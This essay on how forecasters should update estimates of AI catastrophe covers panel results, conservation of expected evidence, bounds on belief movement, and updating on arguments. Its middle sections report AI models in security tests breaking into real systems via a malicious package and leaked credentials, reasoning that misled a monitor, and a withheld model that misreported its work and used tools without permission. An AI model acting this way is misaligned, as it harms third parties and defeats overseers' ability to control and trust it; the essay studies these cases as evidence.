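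The underestimates mainly justify correcting forecasts of timing. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, or similarly transformative AI, arrives by 2070. Someone who trusts their judgement of the danger but not of the timing could therefore multiply their 0.38% estimate by a little over four. A larger increase would require a reason to think that they also misjudged what such AI would do.

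The panel's eighth wave, which closed on 11 May 2026, provides a newer measure of how forecasters respond to news. It repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Answers use Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (of the century) and agriculture at 9 (of the millennium). Over nine months, the mean answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

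The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. But about three quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

A rise on this scale doesn't mean that panellists have become more afraid of AI. Agriculture ranks high on it because it changed how nearly everyone lives. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. At most, the rise suggests that panellists now consider very powerful AI more likely by 2040. A forecaster would need other evidence to raise their estimate of the danger.

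### Claude's break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during security tests in which the model was told to find secret information on a fictional target. The model was also told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran the model from points midway through the episode, with stronger signs that the systems were real. It mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

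A worried forecaster can point out that Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation persuaded the monitor too. If a catastrophe happens, it may well come from systems whose reasoning leads them to harmful actions and also misleads their overseers.

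The unworried forecaster can also cite evidence. In the tests, the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect released models. They never tried to hide what they had done or to work together, and they kept to the task. Two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulated version, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, had called an earlier break-in by an OpenAI test agent "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's first disclosure.

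McKerchar's reading explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept going despite signs that its targets were real. He also wrote before the September assessment. Anthropic had regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures in July, but by September it had concluded that they involved biased reasoning and recklessness.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the four incidents on 30 July, so anyone who updated then should not update on those three again. The September report added a fourth incident, involving an early version of an older model, along with the changed diagnosis and the follow-up experiments. It also described a search of about 481 million records that found nothing else as serious. The July disclosure was itself partly expected, because OpenAI had reported nine days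 earlier that some of its models had broken out of a test environment.

The incidents are also evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, since the models worked on their own for roughly 10 to 34 hours. But someone who already gives powerful AI a 90% chance can raise that estimate only slightly.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

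*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), from the Associated Press, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), from TheWrap, covered the same decision. All three journalists relied on Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Someone who read all three articles learned of one decision and should update on it once.

The news combines a bad sign with a good one, because the model failed its tests and the company then held it back. The probability of hearing both is

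P(fails and is held back | H) = P(fails | H) × P(is held back | fails, H)

and likewise for not-H. A worried forecaster might think failure more likely if a catastrophe is coming, at 60% against 40%. They might also think a company less likely to hold a failed model back in such a world, at 60% against 70%. The products are 36% and 28%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. An unworried forecaster might put failure at 40% either way, since building new models is hard whether or not disaster lies ahead, and put the chance of holding it back at 50% against 70%. The products are then 20% and 28%, a ratio of about 0.7, so the news is mildly reassuring.

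How surprising the decision was depends on what people knew beforehand. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from use inside the company. After the break-in by its own models in July, it had also delayed some large training runs until it had put stricter safety and security requirements in place. A serious test will sometimes block a model in either kind of world. But companies had rarely cancelled a release for such reasons, so the news still carried some information.

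The next table shows how both forecasters update on the year's news, using invented but defensible probabilities. The catastrophe is AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Each pair gives the probability of a news item if the catastrophe will happen and if it won't, given all earlier news.

| News | Worried forecaster's pair | Credence after | Unworried forecaster's pair | Credence after |
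| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | – | 30% | – | 1% |
| Anthropic's July disclosure | 80%, 40% | 46% | 60%, 50% | 1.2% |
| What was new in September | 60%, 45% | 53% | 44%, 40% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | 36%, 28% | 60% | 20%, 28% | 0.9% |

The same news doubles the worried forecaster's credence and leaves the unworried forecaster's slightly lower than it began, so their views move apart. If the worried forecaster had treated the September report as entirely new incidents and applied the July ratio of 2 again, they would have reached 63% at that stage instead of 53%.

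Readers can dispute any pair in the table more easily than they can dispute 60% and 0.9%. The disagreement over the July disclosure is largely about whether a model ordered to attack a fictional target would be much less likely to break into real systems in a world where AI turns out to be safe. Further experiments could help answer that, for example by measuring how often models stop when they have clear evidence that a target is real.

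### From 2.76% to 17.42%

When people publish their reasoning, readers can see whether news or something else changed their minds. In June 2025, a blogger put the chance that AI will doom humanity by 2040 at 2.76%, and about a year later put it at 17.42%. News explains only a small part of the increase, even though there were many reports that year of rapid progress and misbehaving models.

The first estimate had two stages. The writer assigned probabilities to a list of claims that would each avert doom, such as that powerful AI isn't coming soon, and arrived at 30.63%. The writer then multiplied this by three "Bayes factors", which is another name for likelihood ratios:

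- 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed
- 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk very low
- 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed

The product is 2.76%, but a likelihood ratio should multiply the odds, not the probability, which gives 3.8%. The mistake matters more for higher starting probabilities. One reader noticed that the three factors multiply to 0.09, so the writer's method could never give more than 9%, even for someone who began almost certain of doom.

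The follow-up gives the 2025 figures as 37.5% before the adjustments and 3.38% after them. By 2026, the unadjusted figure had risen to 42.22%. The writer had become more confident that powerful AI will exist by 2040, and less hopeful that intelligence leads to moral behaviour, partly because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. But these incidents also suggested that danger would appear gradually and that companies and governments would respond, so the writer raised the estimated chance of people stopping a dangerous AI in time from 20% to 30%.

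With the old adjustments, an increase from 37.5% to 42.22% would have raised the final estimate only from 3.38% to 3.8%. Nearly all the rest came from changing the adjustments. The writer dropped the first factor, on the grounds that earlier prophets of doom were a poor comparison and that nobody could have survived to observe an extinction. The third went because the writer no longer believed that insiders' silence had been a sign of safety, and because many of them had since spoken out. Instead of the second, the writer averaged the 42.22% with the superforecasters' latest median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

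0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new method, applied to the 2025 figure of 37.5%, would have given 15.5%. Changed views about AI therefore account for 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points of the 14-point increase, depending on which method one holds fixed. Correcting a bad method is a good reason to change an estimate, but it doesn't mean the world has become more dangerous.

The writer trusted the superforecasters less partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad. That is a fair reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to doubt their judgement of the danger. The writer had also already used the year's progress to raise the chance of powerful AI by 2040. The same fact can be evidence about both AI and the people forecasting it, but a forecaster who uses it twice should check that the second update doesn't just repeat the first.

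The writer admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that averaging on a logarithmic scale was also an option. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. Ordinary averaging with 80% of the weight on the superforecasters gives 9.1%. Either choice would have changed the published number more than everything the writer had learned about AI that year did.

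## Why a rational forecaster cannot expect to become more worried

A coherent person's estimate can rise sixfold in a year, as the blogger's did. But nobody who updates by conditionalization can expect their credence to rise on average, even slightly. Their present credence already equals the average of the credences they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Yudkowsky named this theorem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and the proof takes two lines:

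P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The first line holds because E is either true or false, and the second applies the definition of conditional probability. Someone who conditionalizes will adopt the credence P(H | E) on learning that E is true and P(H | not-E) on learning that it is false, so the second line is the average of their possible future credences in H.

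Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and thinks next year's news has an 80% chance of raising this to 11%. In the other 20% of cases their credence must fall to 6% on average, because 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 6% = 10%.

It also follows that a piece of evidence and its absence can't both support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee described how accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, because they said witches pretend to be good. By the same rule, someone who would worry more if a test caught an AI deceiving its developers must worry at least slightly less if the test finds no deception. Carlsmith recalls a worried person saying in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which is incoherent.

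The theorem is about one person and one fixed proposition. "Catastrophe within the next ten years" is not fixed, because the ten years start later each time someone asks. A person who expects powerful AI around 2040 can foresee giving a higher answer in 2035 than in 2026. The person must also expect to conditionalize and not to forget anything. Under a related rule in philosophy, the Reflection Principle, people should defer to their future selves. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) amends this rule for cases where the future self has lost information. Finally, the theorem assumes someone who already knows every logical truth, so it does not cover changes that come from thinking through an argument.

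### Fear that arrives with the next model

Carlsmith applied the theorem to AI in 2023, soon after GPT-4 frightened many people who hadn't been worried before. Their reaction could be reasonable if they hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, or if they had also learned that experts were worried. But anyone who expects the next impressive model to frighten them should already be more worried.

In his example, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of doom at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% otherwise, so their credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while the model is still far off, they might guess that it would raise the risk only to 20%, which gives a credence of 18%. They might then agree that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event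 of doom, even though they will by then think the ticket is worth $50.

Carlsmith believes he made this mistake. In 2021 he estimated the risk at 5% and the chance of APS systems at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that once he faced machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion.

Carlsmith's explanation is that people can believe something in the abstract while their feelings respond only to what they can see or picture. Young men who went off to war might have agreed that the trenches would be horrible, but many didn't feel it until they got there. Everyone knows they will die, yet a fatal diagnosis still changes how people see their lives. In April 2023 Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI agents that held a Valentine's Day party in a simulated world. He felt more inclined to believe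 he was living in a simulation too, although he would have said beforehand that he was very likely to see something like this one day. He once took his lack of fear about AI as a sign that his stated worries might be exaggerated, but he now gives that lack of fear less weight.

A forecaster's future fear is not always a better guide than their current estimate. People with a fear of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now, because the fear is not a response to evidence. Carlsmith says that whether to trust one's future self is a matter of judgement, and he trusts his about AI because that self will have more data. This reason is convincing for what AI systems can do, which people learn by using them, but less so for the danger, because an impressive conversation with one model reveals little about whether developers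 can control a stronger one.

### How likely a large rise can be

The theorem also limits the chance a person can give to a large rise in their credence. Suppose someone at 10% gives a probability q to ever reaching 50%. They plan to write down their credence on the first day it reaches 50%, or at the end if it never does. The average of what they expect to write down must still be 10%. With probability q the number is at least 50%, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

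10% ≥ q × 50%, which means q ≤ 20%

A rational forecaster with credence p can assign a probability of at most p/c to ever reaching a higher credence c. They can't think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold.

| Credence now | Maximum chance of ever reaching 10% | Of ever reaching 50% | Of ever reaching 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
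| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | – | 20% | 11% |

The same limits apply to pessimists. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99% has a 1% credence in safety, so they can assign at most a 2% chance to their risk estimate ever falling to 50%.

Carlsmith uses the bound to question people who say they will take the risk seriously once it has academic support. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom below 0.1% but would raise it above 1% if a leading journal published the case for doom. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, that possibility alone requires their present credence to be above 0.1%, so their estimates are inconsistent.

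A coherent forecaster is also unlikely to swing back and forth often, as Carlsmith did when his moods moved his estimate between 1% and 10%. A coherent person at 1% should give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, and from there at most a 91% chance to returning to 1%, so the chance of three such round trips is below one in a thousand. Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, the swings don't come from new evidence, and an average over many days may be a better guide to what the person believes than any one answer.

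When someone goes from 0.1% to 10%, either they have learned something they should have considered at most 1% likely, or at least one of the two credences was mistaken. The theorem doesn't show which. Carlsmith warns people not to keep an estimate low just to look consistent with their earlier one, since the earlier one may have been wrong.

### Why rational forecasts drift

The theorem requires only that the expected change in a rational forecast be zero. The forecast can still be more likely to go up than down. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, has a 99% chance of becoming more confident. That likely rise is only one percentage point, and it is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

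Gregory Lewis, a forecaster, points out that credence usually drifts steadily on questions with a deadline. In the earlier example of a 10% risk by 2100 with a constant yearly hazard, one quiet year lowers the person's credence to 9.87%. Beforehand, they see a 99.86% chance of this small fall and a 0.14% chance of a jump to 100%.

Even without a deadline effect, people should often expect to become more confident in whatever they already think likely. In Lewis's example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the 2022 French election. If Macron really was the favourite, the next piece of news was more likely to help him than to hurt him. The forecaster could therefore have expected a two-in-three chance of moving to 63% and a one-in-three chance of moving to 54%.

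By this reasoning, someone who thinks doom unlikely should usually expect to worry less over time. Carlsmith, who credits Grace with the example, describes an exception. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a tenth of such waterfalls are deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see an all-clear sign further along. There is therefore an 80% chance that they see no sign and their estimate rises to 10%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is probably coming, and probably safe, can likewise expect to worry more before they worry less, but with the same numbers their estimate would rise only to about 10%.

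*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a longer rise in estimated risk. Suppose AI will destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to align it in the next ten years. There is a 50% chance that someone will, and the solution is equally likely to come in any of those years. After a year without a solution, the risk rises from 50% to 52.6%. After five, it is 67%. If someone finds a solution, it drops to zero. A person in this position shouldn't jump straight to 100% just because their estimate keeps rising. A commenter adds that a steady rise can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, for example when one acquaintance after another announces that they are now worried. In that case, the forecaster should undo some of the updates rather than extrapolate from them.

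If other people's forecasts keep moving towards a forecaster's own, that is only weak evidence that the forecaster is more accurate. In Lewis's example, the consensus gives 90% to each of ten events, and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine events happen, so the consensus moves towards the overconfident forecaster nine times out of ten. But the overconfident forecaster is less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.098 against 0.090 for the consensus. So people who have long predicted doom can't show that they are better forecasters just by pointing out that others have become more worried.

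### How much a credence should move

Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a rational person's estimate may change often. Suppose a credence starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is nearly five changes a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because some events cause large changes, but still thinks an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

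A commenter named Lawrence objected that the result depends heavily on the model. Steps of ten points instead of one would reduce the average from 2,500 to 25. If a 50% chance of doom is spread evenly over ten years and there is no other evidence, the forecaster's credence falls by at most about 0.2 points in a quiet week. The forecaster makes a large update only if doom happens. Other readers saw no reason why evidence about AI should arrive in small, regular pieces.

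Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that some reasonable models produce frequent one-point changes and others don't. They also agreed that superforecasters make many small changes, and that rounding their forecasts reduces accuracy on near-term questions. Neither recommends trying to change a forecast every week.

The number of steps varies, but a more general quantity doesn't. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a coherent person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the credence changes from p to q, and the average of q is p, then both are equal to

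average of q² − p²

Uncertainty falls to zero once a question is settled, so the total expected movement is p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For someone who starts at 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A one-percentage-point change counts as 0.01², or 0.0001, so the total equals 900 one-point changes or nine ten-point changes. The expected movement is the same if all the evidence comes at once. The estimate then has a 90% chance of falling to zero, a movement of 0.01, and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, a movement of 0.81, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

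The rule gives the average total movement over everything that might happen, so one person's total can exceed 0.09 without any mistake. Augenblick and Rabin show that a coherent person who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 1.64. Eleven swings between 10% and 50% would exceed that. Very little movement in a single record isn't evidence of a mistake either. In the constant-hazard example, the person has a 90% chance of drifting down to zero with total movement of only about 0.0001.

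Random error in people's reports can make them appear to change their minds too much. If the error in each report has a standard deviation of two percentage points, every new report adds 0.0008 to the expected movement. A person whose real credence never changed would use up the whole 0.09 in about 113 weekly reports. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) works out the same effect for AI agents. Augenblick and Rabin note that if the person's belief itself fluctuates at random, the extra movement is a real failure of rationality, not measurement error.

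The test also has no fixed limit for forecasts of dates. A forecaster's expected arrival date for powerful AI could jump back and forth by decades, and the test could not show incoherence unless the forecaster also stated how uncertain they were about the date.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose credences moved too much on some questions tended to have the same problem on others, so excess movement seems to be a trait of the individual forecaster. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

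One possible cause is that people overreact to weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI, people who follow the news daily may change their estimates too much after minor reports and too little after major ones.

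### What a published series can show

Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested this way, because both the people and the question change. If five people who estimate 30% join a panel of ten who estimate 5%, the panel's mean rises from 5% to 13.3% although nobody has changed their mind. The median in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at 5%, but the respondents were different each time, so individuals may have changed their minds a great deal or not at all.

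Forecasters who answer the same question repeatedly all live through the same events, so if a thousand of them become more worried after one surprising year, that is closer to one observation than to a thousand. Showing that they update badly would require their forecasts on many unrelated questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeats some questions, but its rising ratings of AI's effect on society are not probabilities of a single event.

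A repeated rise could also mean that forecasters are slow to change their minds. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasters who dislike moving far from their last forecast, so they report a compromise between it and their new best estimate. Someone at 10% whose evidence supports 20% might report 15%, then 17.5%, then 18.8%, with no new evidence after the first step. An outsider who sees only the forecasts can't tell this apart from a real series of worrying discoveries.

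### Forecasts written before the event

Deciding in advance how to respond to an event helps only if the event would be informative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such events. The researchers interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, all or nearly all of them superforecasters, then estimated the chance of each event and the risk of extinction with and without it.

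The study ranks questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their credence. If U is extinction and c is the event in question, it is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not-c) × D(P(U | not-c), P(U))

where D measures the size of a change from p to q:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the value of learning whether the event happens is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. Learning whether extinction will happen would have the maximum value, 0.325. They should therefore expect learning about the event to remove about 14% of their uncertainty. An event that would change their credence enormously may still have a low value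 of information if it almost certainly won't happen.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an ineffective response. It removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

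These figures suggest that no single event the interviewees thought of would come close to settling the matter for this group. But they describe what eight people expected to learn, based on judgements made in a minute or less per question. The forecasters may not update as they said they would, which the researchers hope to check when answers start to arrive in 2030.

Writing down the answers can also expose disagreements about whether an event should raise or lower estimates of risk. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems seriously restricted people's rights, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. A reader asked why such a warning wouldn't lower the risk by alarming governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they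 might not expect such an incident to provoke a useful response. In the institute's earlier adversarial collaboration, the concerned group said that a series of escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimate.

### Dorst's case for predictable change

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can sometimes rationally predict which way their beliefs will move on average. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical essay that quotes him, gives his example of a student who is undecided about whether guns increase safety and is about to attend a liberal college. The student can predict that they will leave with a more liberal view. Someone about to join a group of worried AI researchers could similarly predict that they will become more worried.

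Dorst attributes this to ambiguous evidence, which can leave a rational person unsure what it is rational to conclude. In his example, someone tosses a coin and Haley then sees a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, the gaps can be filled to make an English word, as P_A_ET can become "planet". If it landed tails, no word fits. Haley has seven seconds to look, and if there is a word, she has a 50% chance of finding it.

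On the standard Bayesian account, she becomes certain of heads if she finds a word and otherwise drops to one third. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%, as the theorem requires. But Dorst thinks a string with a hidden word may look subtly word-like, even when Haley can't be sure that it does. In that case, he argues, the rational credence is two thirds. The average is now

0.5 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 ≈ 58%

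so Haley can expect to become more confident of heads.

The essay replies that Haley either notices something word-like or doesn't. If she does, what she notices is part of her evidence, and she could have decided beforehand what to conclude from it. If she had credences for every combination of observations and outcomes, the average would again be 50%. The essay accepts that real people can't keep track of so many credences, but regards the resulting drift as a flaw to correct rather than as rational.

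A commenter tries to turn the drift into a sure loss for Haley. Her expected credence in heads after the search is 52%, so the commenter buys a $1 bet on heads for 50 cents now and, for another 48 cents, the right to a $1 bet on tails after the search. One of the bets must win, so the commenter gets $1 for 98 cents. But this works only if Haley agrees in advance to sell the second bet at its expected price. If she sells it at whatever price seems fair to her after the search, she loses money on average but not every time.

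Dorst's example also depends on Haley not knowing what her credence should be. In his model, two thirds is the right credence only when there is a word, so if she could tell that two thirds was right, she would know that the coin had landed heads. The exception is therefore hard to apply to someone who publishes a 10% risk of AI catastrophe and expects to publish 20% after the next AI model. They may be unsure what their evidence supports, but if they trust their later judgement, they have no reason to wait for that model before raising their estimate.

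## Changing a credence because of an argument

Much of the debate about AI risk consists of arguments about facts everyone already knows. Under the standard Bayesian theory, such arguments should have no effect on anyone's credences. The probability axioms require certainty in every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possible case. Someone who is certain of an argument's premises must therefore already be certain of everything that follows from them, however long the proof. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

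It also covers premises that are only probable. If two premises together entail a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(first premise is false) + P(second premise is false)

Suppose someone gives 90% to "companies will build AI that surpasses humans by 2100" and 90% to "if they do, people will lose control by 2100". To be coherent, they must give at least 80% to people losing control by 2100. If they give it 5%, an argument that puts the premises side by side exposes the mistake. They can fix it by raising the 5% or by lowering their credence in a premise.

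Known facts cause a related problem. *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, by Eells, describes the standard account, on which evidence E supports a hypothesis H for a person if P(H | E) is higher than P(H). But if the person is already certain of E, the two probabilities are equal. A new argument that familiar facts about AI companies are evidence for catastrophe could then never change the credence of anyone already certain of those facts.

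### Learning by thinking

The statistician I. J. Good accepted that probabilities can change through thinking alone. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from any position, yet a player's credence that White is winning should change as they work through the moves. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a similar change in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI. After only about ten minutes on the question, the concerned group treated a series of escalating, deadly incidents as one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour, they thought such incidents would lower their estimate of the risk. Good's view allows for this change but offers no test of whether the later answer is better.

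In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, under which a person has to be certain only of the logical truths they know. Someone may know that A is true and that A implies B, and still not know B because they have never put the two together. Hacking's standard fits the betting argument well. If a person gives 10% to the millionth digit of pi being 7, a bookmaker can be sure of winning money from them only by knowing the digit, which the person doesn't know.

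On this view, the person with credences of 90%, 90% and 5% makes no mistake until they notice what the premises imply. An argument can change their mind by making them notice. The drawback of Hacking's standard is that a forecaster could avoid all criticism by never working out the consequences of their beliefs.

To address a problem from the history of physics, Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 to treat "H entails E" as a proposition that a person can be unsure of and later learn. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory, although they already knew about the shift. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, calls this the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge". In Garber's account, the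 physicists learned that the theory entails the shift, and they could conditionalize on that.

The usual Bayesian calculation then applies. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a theory on which AI is very dangerous. They think the theory has a 75% chance of turning out to explain some puzzling known behaviour of AI models if it is true, and a 25% chance if it is false. When they learn from an argument that the theory does explain the behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 3 and their credence rises to 25%.

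Garber proved that a coherent person's credence can rise in this way, but not that it should. His reasoner also remains certain of every logical truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not", which is still far more than people can manage. And theories about AI usually make the facts they are meant to explain more likely, but seldom entail them.

*Logical Induction* (2016) offers a standard for how credences should improve with thinking time. It treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 50%. A slow but reliable process keeps proving new theorems while computer programs trade at the market's prices. Each program's running time may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the size of the problem. The credences meet the standard if, roughly, no trader can make unlimited profits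 while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market prices each claim in an endless series at 50 cents, and all of them turn out to be true. A trader who buys one share in each gains 50 cents per share, so the total profit has no limit. To prevent this, the prices must rise towards $1, and they often do so long before the proofs arrive. Claims that widely spaced digits of pi are sevens would probably look random to every trader, and if they do, their prices have to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that a reasoner that sets its credences this way comes to trust its own reasoning.

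This shows that credences about logic can be uncertain without being arbitrary. But the standard applies only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days never violates it, so it doesn't determine whether a reader should believe 10% or 60% after finishing an essay. Arguments about AI catastrophe also don't come in long series of similar claims that somebody later proves or refutes.

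### The chance that an argument is flawed

A forecaster who can't check every step of an argument can still ask how likely it is to be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg suggested this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which deals with very small estimates of very large risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. Their formula is a weighted sum:

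P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe | flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%, some 500 times the argument's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The same formula lowers very high estimates.

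| Risk according to the argument | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| One in a billion | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 20% | 91.9% |
| 99.9% | 30% | 10% | 72.9% |

The first two rows show that making an argument's conclusion a thousand times more reassuring barely changes the resulting estimate if the argument is no more reliable. Two of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration finished with an estimate of one in a million. If they would put the risk at 5% without their reasons for confidence, they could allow at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that those reasons were flawed. Few arguments about society or technology deserve that much trust. Even weapons physicists can get a crucial assumption wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen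 bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it was inert, and the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps less if it is likely to share the first one's flaws. Suppose each of two reassuring arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and either would be enough by itself if sound. If the flaws are independent, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from 0.05% to about 0.0006%. If the second has a 20% chance of being flawed when the first is, the total is about 0.01%.

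The formula doesn't provide the last term, the risk if the argument is flawed, so the forecaster has to estimate it from what they would believe without the argument. Two people who agree about the chance of a flaw can reach very different totals because they estimate this term differently.

### Scenarios that nobody had considered

Conditionalization can't handle an argument that describes a possibility the listener had never thought of, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities the listener already has. In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn extend the Bayesian framework with a catch-all for hypotheses not yet thought of, whose probability may have no definite value. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its probability comes from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their probabilities relative to one another.

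Suppose a person considers only two futures, giving 95% to people keeping control of AI and 5% to a rogue AI causing a catastrophe. Then they read about a third, in which companies hand over one decision after another to AI until people have no influence left. They give this future a probability of 10%, and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it happens. The probabilities of the first two fall to 85.5% and 4.5%, still a ratio of 19 to 1, and the total risk of catastrophe rises from 5% to 9.5%. Someone who had already reserved 10% for "something else", and treated half of that as catastrophic, would have started at 9.5% and had no reason to change.

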